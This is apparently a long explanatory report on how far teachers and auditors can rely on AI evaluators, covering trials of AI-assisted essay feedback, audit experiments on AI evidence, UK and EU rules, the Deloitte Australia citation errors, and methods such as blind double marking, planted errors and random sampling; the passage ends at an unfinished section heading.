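AI is safer for commenting on drafts than for marking them, because a student can ignore a bad suggestion. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan. For some essays, the teaching assistants used FeedbackWriter, a tool that found the relevant passages, judged whether the essay met each rubric item and drafted a comment. They could keep, edit or discard each suggestion. For other essays,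 they wrote their comments without the tool. Students swapped conditions for a second assignment, so each received both kinds of feedback.

Students who received the AI-assisted comments improved their essays more when revising, by half a standard deviation, which is roughly enough to move a student from the 50th to the 70th percentile. Michigan Engineering's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can't replace them* adds that the AI-assisted comments covered more of the rubric, and that using the tool helped some assistants understand the rubric better. The trial does not support the headline's claim that AI can't replace instructors, because no students received comments from the AI alone.

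The assistants accepted about 88% of the AI's judgements on whether an essay met a rubric item and changed the other 12%, but we can't tell from these figures how many errors they missed. Assuming all their changes were right, they caught most of the AI's errors if it was wrong 15% of the time, but missed more than half if it was wrong 30% of the time.

On the Saudi exam, AlGhamdi judged 95% of the AI's comments accurate. But only 3 of the AI's 11 comments on drawings that had lost marks correctly explained why. In the Cambridge-led project, the AI wrote three to eight times as much feedback as the original markers. When the researchers limited it to a similar length, staff and students found it hard to tell which comments came from a person, though some liked the AI's comments less once they knew an AI had written them. The University of Cambridge reports that many students said they would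 feel cheated if an AI marked their work. So even accurate AI marks could damage students' trust in their university.

### Rules in England and the European Union

In England, exam boards may not use AI as the only marker of students' work for GCSEs, A levels and other regulated qualifications. Ofqual told all the boards this in September 2023. Ofqual (2024) gives two reasons: its rules require human judgement in marking decisions, and AI marking could be biased, inaccurate or hard to explain. Williamson says using AI as the primary marker would not comply with the rules either.

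Ofqual replaced the 2024 document on 16 July 2026 but said that its "regulatory approach remains the same" in a notice reposted in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*. The official guide *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (June 2026) confirms that examiners recruited and paid by the boards mark all written exams. Ofqual does not regulate university degrees, so its rule would not stop a lecturer from using AI to mark essays.

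Exam boards may still use AI to check human marking, for example by flagging marks that look inconsistent, and Williamson describes this use as promising. The working paper also warns that agreement with human marks is not enough to justify AI marking, because a board needs evidence that the marks reflect what the exam is meant to measure. An AI that rewards complex sentences could agree fairly well with human markers even if its marks did not reflect this. The working paper does not specify how much human involvement would be enough.

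The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, allows AI grading but classes systems that evaluate what students have learned as high-risk, so they require human oversight. It names automation bias as something overseers should stay aware of. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest, so schools and suppliers should check which date applies. The Act does not specify what share of an AI's errors a teacher must catch, so a school could let teachers override any mark and still leave many wrong marks in place.

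## Relying on AI in financial audits

Auditors often have no official answer to compare a company's figures with, whereas a teacher can sometimes check an AI's exam marks against one. Investors and lenders can lose money if an auditor accepts a wrong figure.

### What an auditor does

A company's managers prepare its accounts, and an outside auditor gives an opinion on them. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the audits of listed companies. The PCAOB's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on General Responsibilities of the Auditor* describes a duty to evaluate whether the accounts are "presented fairly". Accounts can meet this standard even if some figures are inexact. Auditors aim for reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute, that the accounts contain no material errors, which are those large enough to affect the decisions of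 people who rely on the accounts.

Auditors need enough relevant and reliable evidence to give this opinion. If a company says a customer owes it $2 million, the company's own invoice is some evidence. A letter from the customer confirming the debt is better, and the customer's payment a few weeks later is better still. More evidence of the same kind doesn't always help, because a thousand invoices from a dishonest sales department prove little more than one. Auditors have no formula for deciding when they have enough evidence, so they have to use their judgement.

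Auditors must show professional scepticism, which means keeping a questioning mind, watching for signs of error or fraud, and assessing evidence critically. A sceptical auditor checks what managers say without assuming that they are lying.

Complex estimates are especially hard to audit. Suppose a company expects a patent to earn $2 million a year for ten years. Money that arrives later is worth less today, so the company reduces each year's earnings using an annual percentage called the discount rate. At a rate of 8% the patent is worth about $13.4 million, and at 10% about $12.3 million. Experts can reasonably disagree about both the rate and the earnings. Even after ten years, the actual earnings would not show whether the forecast was sensible, because a forecast's accuracy depends partly on luck. Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* reports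 that the US Federal Housing Finance Agency named complex valuations as a persistent audit problem.

### When the AI contradicts the client

Much of the research on auditors and AI grew out of an experiment with 170 audit seniors on a bank's loan losses. *Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) is the final version of the study, but the figures here come from the 2019 draft, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*.

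The bank had lent money against property and needed up-to-date property values to estimate its likely losses. The audit firm used three price indices, while the bank used only the two that gave the highest values. By the audit firm's figures, the bank had overstated its profit by $28 million. In one version of the case, the bank applied its indices to every property in the same way, while in the other its loan officers and analysts used their own judgement.

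| How the bank updated property values | Mean correction, evidence from human specialists ($ million) | Mean correction, evidence from AI ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Systematically, from market data | 19.81 | 11.20 |
| By staff judgement | 22.13 | 19.94 |

With a systematic method behind the bank's estimate, the auditors moved 71% of the way to their own firm's figure when that figure came from people, but only 40% when it came from the AI. The systematic method did not prevent bias, because the bank had chosen which indices to use. But it looked more objective, so the auditors rated the bank's evidence more highly. They did so whether the contrary evidence came from people or from the AI, but higher ratings clearly went with smaller moves toward the firm's figure only in the AI groups. The auditors may therefore have been willing to use the AI's evidence unless the bank's evidence looked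 credible.

The evidence that the bank's method made a difference is weaker than it appears in the table. The researchers excluded 29 people who misremembered the source of the evidence or the bank's method. The test of whether the AI's disadvantage depended on the method gives a one-tailed p-value of 0.02 with those people excluded, but 0.16 with all 199 participants included. The published version reports smaller corrections with AI evidence in general, particularly when management used relatively objective inputs. Like the managers who read brief or detailed memos, the seniors had little experience with AI, and only 4% had worked with an AI system on an audit.

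Ulla and Commerford's *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates* (2023) looked at whether the kind of AI matters. They gave 100 auditors, who averaged 7.5 years' experience, the case of an oil and gas company that had cut the value of a patent by $13.2 million. An estimate from the audit firm's software implied that the company should cut another $10.5 million. Some auditors read that the software used learning algorithms, which adapt and improve over time, and others read that it used static ones, which stay the same. The patent's value depended on natural gas prices, so the researchers also varied the price forecasts. Some auditors saw four forecasts that fluctuated and disagreed with each other, and others saw four steadier ones with the same average.

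| Gas price forecasts | Mean correction, learning software ($ million) | Mean correction, static software ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Volatile and conflicting | 6.59 | 4.97 |
| Steady | 5.74 | 6.73 |

When prices were uncertain, auditors relied more on software that could learn than on static software. The test of whether uncertainty changed the software's effect had a one-tailed p-value of 0.04 (about 0.09 two-tailed), which is weak evidence on its own. A second experiment found a similar pattern among 145 people with business degrees, who valued the patent themselves before seeing the software's estimate. With uncertain prices, the weight of advice was 0.75 for learning software and 0.63 for static software, compared with 0.62 and 0.64 when prices were steady.

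The auditors in these experiments never saw the software learn anything. They saw the same estimate either way, so a sentence or two about how the software worked was enough to change how far they followed it. Preferring a system that can adapt is reasonable in an unstable market, but the ability to adapt doesn't show that a particular estimate is good. In Gies Business' *Study* (2025), Ulla advises audit firms that how they describe a system can strongly influence how people rely on it. A firm could use that advice to increase reliance on a poor system as easily as on a good one.

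### Auditors who doubt their own skills

Some auditors may discount AI evidence because it makes them feel less competent. *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?* (Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues, 2026, *Contemporary Accounting Research*) describes two experiments on this. The researchers first asked experienced auditors to rank their professional skills. Most put analytical thinking and problem solving near the top, and data analytics and IT near the bottom.

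In the first experiment, some auditors then wrote about the importance of their strongest skill, and others about the importance of their weakest. Next, they assessed a discount rate proposed by a client's managers, in what seemed to be a separate task. A specialist advised that the rate was aggressive, meaning that it made the accounts look better than they should. In every version of the case, the specialist was a person who had the same qualifications and reached the same conclusion, but the specialist relied heavily on AI in some versions and less in others.

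Auditors who had written about their weakest skill discounted the advice more when the specialist relied heavily on AI. They also thought this specialist was less competent. Among auditors who had written about their strongest skill, the difference disappeared. The second experiment added a neutral group who wrote about their commute to work. Auditors who had written about their strengths gave AI-based advice more weight than this group did, so writing about strengths had an effect of its own.

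Moone (2026), in *Study*, reports that the participants came from major audit firms in the Netherlands and completed the tasks on paper under supervision. Sebastian Stirnkorb, one of the researchers, told Moone that the effects were very strong. Neither Moone's article nor the researchers' own article gives the number of participants or the size of the effects, so it is hard to judge how much an audit firm would gain from the exercise.

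Discounting the advice made auditors more willing to accept the managers' rate. They may have felt sceptical because they were doubting a machine, but they became less sceptical of the client. An exercise that makes auditors more open to good AI-based advice could also make them more open to bad advice. The experiments did not test this, because the specialist's advice was sound in every version.

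### How the client's managers respond

An auditor's correction usually has to go through the client's managers, who may resist it. An auditor who expects them to dismiss evidence from an AI has a reason to give that evidence less weight, but this expectation may be wrong.

The Wisconsin School of Business's *Are Financial Managers Ready to Act on AI Audit Data?* (2026) describes an experiment by Emily Griffith, Cassandra Estep and Nikki MacKenzie. They asked 115 financial executives, mostly chief executives, finance chiefs or controllers, to value a fictional company's patent after seeing an auditor's estimate. The company and the auditor each used either human specialists or an AI system for their valuations.

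When the company used AI for its own estimate, executives moved nearly 20% closer to the auditor's estimate if it came from an AI than if it came from a person, a difference of $1,045,391 in the patent's value. When the company used human specialists, executives rated the auditor's AI and human estimates as almost equally reasonable. A manager who relies on an AI estimate would find it awkward to object to an auditor doing the same.

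The researchers gave executives a scenario that stated whether the company used AI, so the experiment shows how people respond to that scenario. It did not compare real companies that use AI with those that don't, and therefore does not establish the conclusion in the school's article that companies already using AI trust AI audits more.

*The Impact of AI-Generated Audit Evidence on Auditor-Client Negotiations* also found that managers were willing to concede more when the evidence came from an AI than from human specialists, provided the proposed correction fell within the range they had expected. So auditors who play down AI evidence to avoid an argument may be giving in to an objection the client would not have made.

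### Warnings about overreliance

Regulators worry more about the opposite error. In November 2025, George Botic, then the PCAOB's acting chair, said that the board could not take a "wait and see" approach to AI, according to the Center for Audit Quality (2025). His speech, PCAOB's *Artificial Intelligence and Cryptocurrency*, warns that AI could erode auditors' critical thinking and scepticism. Botic was giving a personal view, and the research he cited for this warning was on university students. Those who used language models for writing and research made less mental effort and reasoned less well than those who used ordinary search.

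A month later, Botic told an accounting conference that AI had improved how auditors assess risk, but that relying on it too much might undermine their scepticism and judgement, according to the law firm King & Spalding. Botic's successor, Jim Logothetis, seems more optimistic. *PCAOB's Logothetis* (Hood, 2026) reports that he thinks AI will make accounting stronger, although it can do only part of an auditor's job.

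Peecher and colleagues cite a survey by Caseware, an audit software company, in which 88% of auditors said AI tools risk undermining professional judgement. In the University of Hamburg's *AI in auditing*, some auditors welcome gains in quality and speed, while others fear over-reliance. These findings are opinions about what might happen and don't show how often auditors accept wrong answers.

In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters predict that auditors who hand a task to generative AI will feel less motivated and so make worse judgements in their next task. In their planned experiments, some auditors would do a task on loan losses themselves and others would have an AI do it. Junior auditors would then answer questions about their motivation and solve puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem, while more senior auditors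 would do a second audit task.

The researchers would choose a first task that the AI can do well, so that any harm would come from not having done the work rather than from the AI's mistakes. If their predictions are right, a firm could check everything its AI produces, find no errors, and still get worse audits. The document is a proposal, so it contains predictions but no results.

Some evidence also suggests that AI can improve audits. Holmstrom and Peters cite research in which audit firms that invested in AI did better audits and charged lower fees. *AI: Building Better Independent Auditors?* (2026) reports that the PCAOB's inspectors found serious deficiencies in 5% of the EY audits they inspected in 2025, down from 28% in 2024. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, including more use of AI. However, King & Spalding report that preliminary 2025 results also improved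 across the six largest firms and the other firms that the PCAOB inspects every year, so EY's investment may explain only part of the change.

### Why auditors can make both errors

Before they had AI, auditors sometimes relied too much on human specialists and sometimes too little. Commerford and Holman cite research in which auditors failed to test the data and assumptions behind specialists' estimates, and other research in which they ignored specialists' work.

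The trouble involved in accepting or doubting the AI may explain much of this. Suppose an AI's evidence suggests that a client's estimate is $10 million too high. An auditor who accepts the evidence has to propose a correction, explain it to managers who don't want it, and defend an assumption that she may not fully understand. If she finds a reason to doubt the AI, she can leave the client's figure as it is. But if the AI gives her a finished summary of a contract, accepting it takes no effort, while doubting it means reading the contract.

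Her starting point also matters. In the first case, the client's figure is already in the accounts, and accepting the AI's answer means moving away from it. In the second, she starts from the AI's summary. Her position is then similar to that of the Greek teachers who started from a suggested score and left much of its error uncorrected.

This explanation fits the evidence, but none of these studies tested it directly. In the experiments with auditors, the AI's evidence, or the advice that relied on it, always went against the client. A good test would include AI evidence that supports the client's figure. If auditors simply distrust machines, they should discount this evidence too. If they prefer the easier course, they should accept it readily, even when it is wrong.

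Several experiments with practising auditors show that they discount contrary evidence from an AI, though a detailed memo may reduce the problem. There is less direct evidence that auditors accept faulty AI drafts too easily. That concern rests mostly on warnings and on research in other fields, such as the trial in which trained physicians did worse when ChatGPT's recommendations contained errors.

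Even so, drafts may be the more common problem. CalCPA's *AI Standard Setting Regulation in Audit Part 1* cites a PCAOB staff report that found firms using generative AI mainly for administrative and research tasks, such as drafting memos. *Generative AI and Professional Judgement*, by Chai, Nicholson and colleagues, also found that staff at a medium-sized UK accounting practice used generative AI for structured, less risky tasks and mostly left complex and risky ones to people. An auditor may therefore see many AI drafts for every AI valuation that contradicts a client, although one wrong valuation could matter more.

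### The UK guidance

CalCPA notes that recent US amendments on technology-assisted analysis do not specifically cover AI, so firms assume that older standards allow them to use it if they validate it properly. The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), addresses AI directly in its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), which covers language models that produce text on request and agentic systems that carry out several steps towards a goal with some independence. The announcement, *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), calls it the first such guidance from any audit regulator and states that human auditors remain accountable for the audit.

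The guidance divides the risks to audit quality into three:

- **Deficient output.** The tool produces something wrong or incomplete.
- **Misused output.** The output is sound, but the auditor misunderstands it. For example, a tool might search contracts for leases and summarise them. An auditor who takes this for a summary of the whole contract could miss a clause that obliges the company to pay for something else.
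- **Non-compliant method.** The tool works and the auditor follows the firm's instructions, but the instructions fall short of auditing standards. A tool may examine every transaction and reveal little about each one, for instance, while the firm's method treats this as stronger evidence than it is.

The guidance then lists five kinds of deficient output. The examples below imagine an AI's summary of the minutes of a company's board meetings.

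| Deficiency | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The AI makes something up | The summary mentions a bank loan that the board never discussed |
| Omission | Something important is missing | The summary leaves out a customer's threat to sue |
| Distortion | The meaning or emphasis changes | The board asked for a valuation of a warehouse, but the summary says it decided to sell |
| Faulty reasoning | The conclusion doesn't follow | The summary concludes that sales are rising because the company hired sales staff |
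| Inconsistency | The output contradicts itself or earlier output without good reason | The summary gives the finance director's bonus as £50,000 on one page and £80,000 on another |

Firms have four kinds of safeguard against deficient output. They can design the AI system well, for instance by splitting a hard task into steps. They can certify it for a particular use, which includes testing it on varied and difficult cases. They can train staff and set rules on when and how to use it. They can also have people review its output, or oversee an agentic system while it works.

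A firm can rely more on one safeguard if another is weak. If a tool does well in tests and staff know how to use it, a lighter review may be enough. If auditors write their own instructions to the AI, central tests are a weaker guide to its performance, and the review may need to be more thorough. The FRC leaves this balance to firms' professional judgement and does not set a maximum error rate. It also accepts that a firm may tolerate more errors from an AI if the audit as a whole is still less likely to miss something than it would be with the alternatives. This is sensible because people also make mistakes, but a firm can make that comparison only if it knows how often its tool and its staff go wrong.

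Under the guidance, reviewers need enough expertise to recognise a deficient output. They should check that it is suitable for its purpose, complete, accurate, internally consistent and consistent with what they know about the company. They should also be sceptical and watch for automation bias. They may need to form their own view for comparison, for example by listing the main risks in the accounts themselves. Much less of the guidance covers the opposite danger, that an auditor will dismiss an AI's sound evidence against a client.

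### What a summary leaves out

One of the FRC's examples is a tool that summarises board minutes. Auditors read minutes to learn about a company and find signs of risk, such as a dispute or a plan to close a factory. The tool first divides the minutes into numbered passages. It then summarises each meeting, looks for themes across the year, and combines the results. Every statement must cite the passage it comes from.

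For example, a summary of 180 pages of board minutes might contain 60 statements, each with a citation. In one statement, the dividend the board approved is wrongly given as £3 million, when the figure in the cited passage is £2 million. The summary also leaves out a line on page 112 recording a customer's threat to sue for £4 million over faulty parts.

A reviewer who follows all 60 citations will reach the passage about the dividend and can see the mistake. If she checks only ten at random, she has a one in six chance of reaching it. But no citation leads to page 112, so she could check all 60 and still not know about the lawsuit. She might finish more confident in the summary, because almost everything in it was right. She may then not ask the company's lawyers about the lawsuit, or ask whether the accounts should include money to pay for it.

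When auditors check ordinary accounts, they test whether recorded sales really happened by picking entries and looking for the documents behind them, but to find out whether anything is missing, they have to start with the documents and look for the entries. A citation in an AI answer helps only with the first kind of check. To find out what the answer left out, the reviewer has to start with the minutes.

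In the FRC's example, the auditor has to read the minutes as well as the summary, and look more closely at the cited passages if the summary contains something surprising or relevant to the risk assessment. The tool therefore saves less time than one might expect, although it can direct the auditor's attention and may pick up something she would have missed. The FRC thinks a more complex system might one day make a lighter review acceptable, but is unsure whether current models could be consistent enough. The AI in the example also has instructions to include anything that might be relevant, which makes omissions less likely but the summary longer.

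Even an auditor who reads the minutes may miss the line on page 112. Like the physicians who saw an AI's suggestion before forming their own judgement, she may defer to the summary if she reads it first, and then skim the minutes. She would be more likely to notice the line if she read the minutes first.

Omissions are harder still to find in the FRC's second example, a tool that gives contracts a risk score and selects the high-scoring ones for testing. If the tool wrongly selects a safe contract, the auditor tests it and finds nothing wrong, but nobody has to look again at a risky contract that the tool wrongly passes over. The firm relies on testing the tool beforehand and does not require auditors to review how it classified each contract. It does ask them to consider whether the selection fits what they know about the company and to stay alert for signs that the tool is missing things.

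### The Deloitte Australia report

False statements can also get past reviewers. In 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report it had commissioned from the accounting firm Deloitte for about A$440,000. The report reviewed a computer system that helps penalise jobseekers who don't meet the conditions of their welfare payments. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited publications that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

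The department published a corrected version in October 2025, which disclosed that Deloitte had used a version of GPT-4o. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the corrections did not affect the report's substance or recommendations.

This was consulting work, not an audit, so it doesn't show how often auditors miss such errors. But the false references got through both Deloitte's review and the department's, even though a reader with no knowledge of welfare law could have exposed them by looking up each title. As in the experiments on citations, the presence of references may have reassured readers who never tried to open them.

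Germer (2026) argues in *The $290,000 proof that AI cannot audit itself* that recent AI hallucinations at large firms support concerns about deep problems with using AI in auditing. The Deloitte case supports a narrower conclusion, that somebody has to open the references before a report goes out. Rudge caught the errors because one of the invented works was a book attributed to a colleague, on a subject outside that colleague's field. If the AI had instead left out an important court ruling, no odd title would have made Rudge suspicious.

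## How to make trust in an AI evaluator match its accuracy

An AI evaluator is an AI system that judges other work, for example by marking an essay or assessing a company's estimate. A university or audit firm can help people's trust in an evaluator match its accuracy by making it easier for each reviewer to judge the answer in front of them, through better explanations, training or a different order of work. It can also measure how often the AI and its reviewers make mistakes and base its rules on those error rates, so that less depends on whether a tired teacher notices a wrong mark.

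### Explanations that argue both sides

Most AI explanations give only reasons for the answer they come with, but an assistant can also give reasons against it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* reports a May 2026 experiment that compared this two-sided format with four others. The 125 participants, all high school graduates, judged an AI's answers to eight hard problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

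Each format had 25 participants. In the table, false trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Accepting answers at random would give 50%.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust, all problems | False trust, problems people said they could not solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 54.3% |
| Model's raw reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 43.9% |
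| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 48.1% |
| Case for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 53.6% |
| Case for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 45.9% |

People who read the cases for and against an answer accepted wrong answers least often. Their rate was 7 percentage points lower than that of people who saw only the answer, and 11 points lower than that of people who read only the case for it. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so even the larger difference could be due to chance.

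On problems people said they could not solve, the raw reasoning did slightly better than the two-sided explanation. The two-sided explanation did best on problems people thought they might solve with more time, where false trust was 35.7%, compared with 51.0% for bare answers. An objection may be most useful to a reader who knows enough to follow it up.

False trust, as the paper defines it, was highest when people saw no explanation, although the paper concludes that one-sided explanations and raw reasoning increase it. One-sided explanations led people to accept more wrong answers, but increased their acceptance of right answers by more. People called one-sided explanations helpful 83% of the time, compared with 72% for two-sided ones, so a developer who chose a format by user ratings would probably choose the one that led people to accept the most wrong answers.

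Arguing against every answer can also make people's judgements less accurate when most answers are right. If the AI had been right 80% of the time and acceptance rates had stayed the same, people would have judged 65% of answers correctly when shown both sides and 68% when shown only the case in favour. The two-sided format therefore suits decisions in which accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

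*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes another design, "evaluative AI", which presents evidence for and against each possible conclusion without recommending one. An auditor would see the arguments for discount rates of 8% and 10%, and choose between them. Listing the alternatives without the evidence may not be enough. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. This helped them considerably on the 46 questions the model got right, but brought no significant gain on the 76 it got wrong.

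### The timing and detail of reasons

Delaying an explanation might give people time to think for themselves. *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 68 people, who each judged six answers to factual questions. Each person saw the AI's reasons either immediately, after a short delay or when they clicked a button. People accepted 89% of answers with immediate reasons, 95% with delayed reasons and 88% with reasons on request. These differences were not statistically significant, but with about 23 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

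The experiment also provides little evidence about whether people catch wrong answers. Half the explanations contained a mistake, but in the example that Sun and colleagues give, the answer was still right. The AI correctly answered that Miami is not on the American West Coast, but its explanation placed Miami in California. Anyone who rejected the answer because of that mistake would have been wrong. Faulty explanations lowered acceptance from 94% to 86%, so people did pay some attention to the explanations.

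More detailed evidence can make people trust an AI less without changing what they do. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) had 26 researchers edit AI-written text about scientific papers. One version of the software matched each of the AI's claims to evidence in the papers, flagged claims without support, and showed what the AI had left out. The researchers trusted the AI less with this version than with ordinary citations, but they did not change its text significantly more. They were short of time, and some found the screen cluttered.

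### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A firm can also require people to record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Psychologists call this a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think about a case when they might otherwise just accept the AI's suggestion. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), such measures reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do in one-off decisions. But it cites a study of 373 people in which three such measures failed to reduce bias in decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The measures were least effective for people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking.

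In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who saw the AI's diagnosis first scored 85% and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that was not significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points). On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, those who saw the AI's diagnosis first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

This result makes sense because the AI was usually better than the clinician here, so being drawn towards its answer should help more often than it hurts. Deciding first should be more useful when the AI is often wrong or when the reviewer knows something it doesn't.

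Having the clinician go first can also influence the AI. Clinicians who went first gave the AI their diagnoses along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the clinician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's analysis 48% of the time when the clinician had gone first, and 3% of the time when the AI had. The AI's agreement was therefore not a fully independent second opinion, because it partly repeated the clinician's view. To avoid this, the software could have the AI answer before it receives the clinician's view, and then show both.

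### Training people to question AI

Short courses on how AI works have had mixed results. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 Estonian school students maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggested solutions, half of which were wrong. Beforehand, 19 students read a text on how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it well, while the other 17 read only a general introduction.

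| Text | Wrong suggestions accepted | Right suggestions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| General introduction | 55.9% | 19.1% |
| Full text | 48.7% | 36.8% |

The fall in overreliance was not statistically significant, but the rise in underreliance was. The full text seems to have made students more suspicious of ChatGPT without helping them see when it was wrong. They spent only about four minutes reading it. Puppart and Aru cite an earlier experiment in which a five-minute text reduced both errors, though with a different kind of AI.

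A longer workshop had better results. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. The pupils solved science problems with a chatbot, and 76 of them had attended a two-hour workshop two days earlier, where they practised judging prompts and answers. For half the problems, the researchers suggested a prompt that left out important information. After using such a prompt, pupils who had attended the workshop asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. The workshop group was also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct.

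The school assigned whole classes to the workshop according to the timetable, so the classes may have differed beforehand. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. The study doesn't show whether the effect lasted beyond two days.

People can also learn the course material without improving on a broader test. In *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025), trainees on an AI course scored higher on quizzes after each unit but did not score significantly higher on general tests of AI literacy. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when ChatGPT's advice contained errors.

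Warnings about particular answers look more promising than general advice. The 2026 trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on the ratings of three other AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

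The trial can't show how much of this came from the traffic light, because the same physicians saw both pieces of information. The researchers also planted the errors, so the other models were not especially likely to make the same ones. The other models might miss more of ChatGPT's natural mistakes, since models often make similar mistakes.

### Blind double marking

Even with these aids, an organisation can't assume that people will catch the AI's errors. It can test whether they do by having a person and the AI mark the same work, neither with access to the other's mark. If the marks differ by more than a set amount, a third marker decides without knowing which one came from the AI.

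If the person and the AI each get 5% of yes-or-no decisions wrong, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on 9.5% of cases, which go to the third marker. They will both be wrong on 0.25%, and these errors will be missed because the two agree. If they tend to make the same mistakes, they will disagree less often and more errors will be missed.

It also helps to have two people mark the same sample of work, because their disagreement shows how closely an AI could be expected to match either of them. Clerc and colleagues had several people independently mark a random tenth of their pupils' answers before letting GPT-4o mark the rest. Agreement was 0.74 among the people alone and 0.75 with GPT-4o included, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A university could run the same test each time it changed the model or the assignment.

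### Planted errors

Double marking measures the AI's accuracy, but a university also needs to know how well its reviewers catch the AI's errors. It can test them by planting errors, as the trials with physicians did. Suppose it adds 40 essays with deliberately wrong AI marks to the piles that teachers review, and the teachers correct 12. Their catch rate is 30%, though with only 40 essays the true rate could be from about 18% to 45%.

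If the AI gives 10,000 marks and 5% are wrong, teachers who catch 30% of the errors will correct 150 of the 500 wrong marks. The other 350, or 3.5% of all marks, will reach students. A 30% catch rate is realistic for hard judgements. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram experiment in which the less experienced radiologists did worse than that.

Without the planted errors, the university would see only the 150 corrections and might conclude that the AI was 98.5% accurate. Few corrections can mean that the AI is accurate or that nobody is checking closely. Dividing the 150 corrections by the 30% catch rate gives a better estimate, which is that there were originally 500 errors.

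This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. A mark of 5 for an excellent essay is much easier to notice than a mark of 58 that should be 64. The test should also include marks known to be right, to see how often teachers change them. The university has to remove the planted marks before they count.

### Random sampling

To estimate how many wrong outputs remain, a firm can check a random sample thoroughly. If a share *p* of all outputs is wrong, the chance of finding no errors among *n* randomly chosen ones is

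(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the error rate is 1%, the chance of finding no errors in a sample of 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. If a careful checker finds no errors in 300 outputs, the firm can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. In general, when a checker finds no errors in *n* outputs, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3 divided by *n*. For 30 outputs with no errors, the limit is about 10%. A single error among 300 raises the limit from about 1% to about 1.6%.

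The rule assumes that the firm picks each output separately and at random. This matters most when errors cluster. Suppose a company has 100 suppliers that each send 100 invoices, and an AI misreads every invoice from two of them because of an unusual layout. The error rate is 2%, and a random sample of 300 invoices would almost certainly include some of the errors. But if an auditor saves time by picking three suppliers at random and checking all 300 of their invoices, she has a 94% chance of finding no errors.

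An AI can also have a low overall error rate but a high one for a small group. If it misjudges every essay by students with a particular disability, and they write 0.5% of the essays, its overall error rate may still be under 1%. The university would need to check a separate sample of those students' essays to detect the problem.

The 3/*n* limit also assumes that the checker recognises every error. If she catches only 30% of them, a clean sample of 300 shows only that the error rate is below about 3.3%, because 3 ÷ (300 × 0.3) = 0.033. If the checker is another copy of the same model, it may catch even fewer, and a clean sample would then be very weak evidence that the error rate is low.

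### When a check is worth its cost

The simple rule for when to check an answer assumes that a check would reveal any mistake. If a check can miss some, it is worth making when

chance of error × chance the check finds it × loss from the error > cost of the check

Suppose that 2% of an AI's contract summaries contain a serious error, that a reviewer would find 60% of these errors, and that each one missed costs £5,000. Checking a summary then saves an average of 0.02 × 0.6 × £5,000 = £60, so a check that costs £25 is worth making. If the reviewer found only 20% of the errors, the check would save £20, less than it costs. A thorough check can therefore be better value than a quick skim, even at twice the cost.

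Reviewers can also introduce errors. If this reviewer wrongly changed 1% of the correct summaries, and each mistake cost the same £5,000, she would add an average loss of 0.98 × 0.01 × £5,000 = £49 per summary. The check would then be worth £11, which is less than it costs.

The loss in the formula should include other people's losses. A wrong mark may keep a student off a course without harming the university, so a university that counted only its own losses would check too little. Some random checks are also worth making even when the formula doesn't justify them, because a firm that checks only suspicious outputs never learns how many errors are in the rest. These random checks also provide an estimate of the chance of error, which is used in the formula.

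### Who should decide when person and AI disagree

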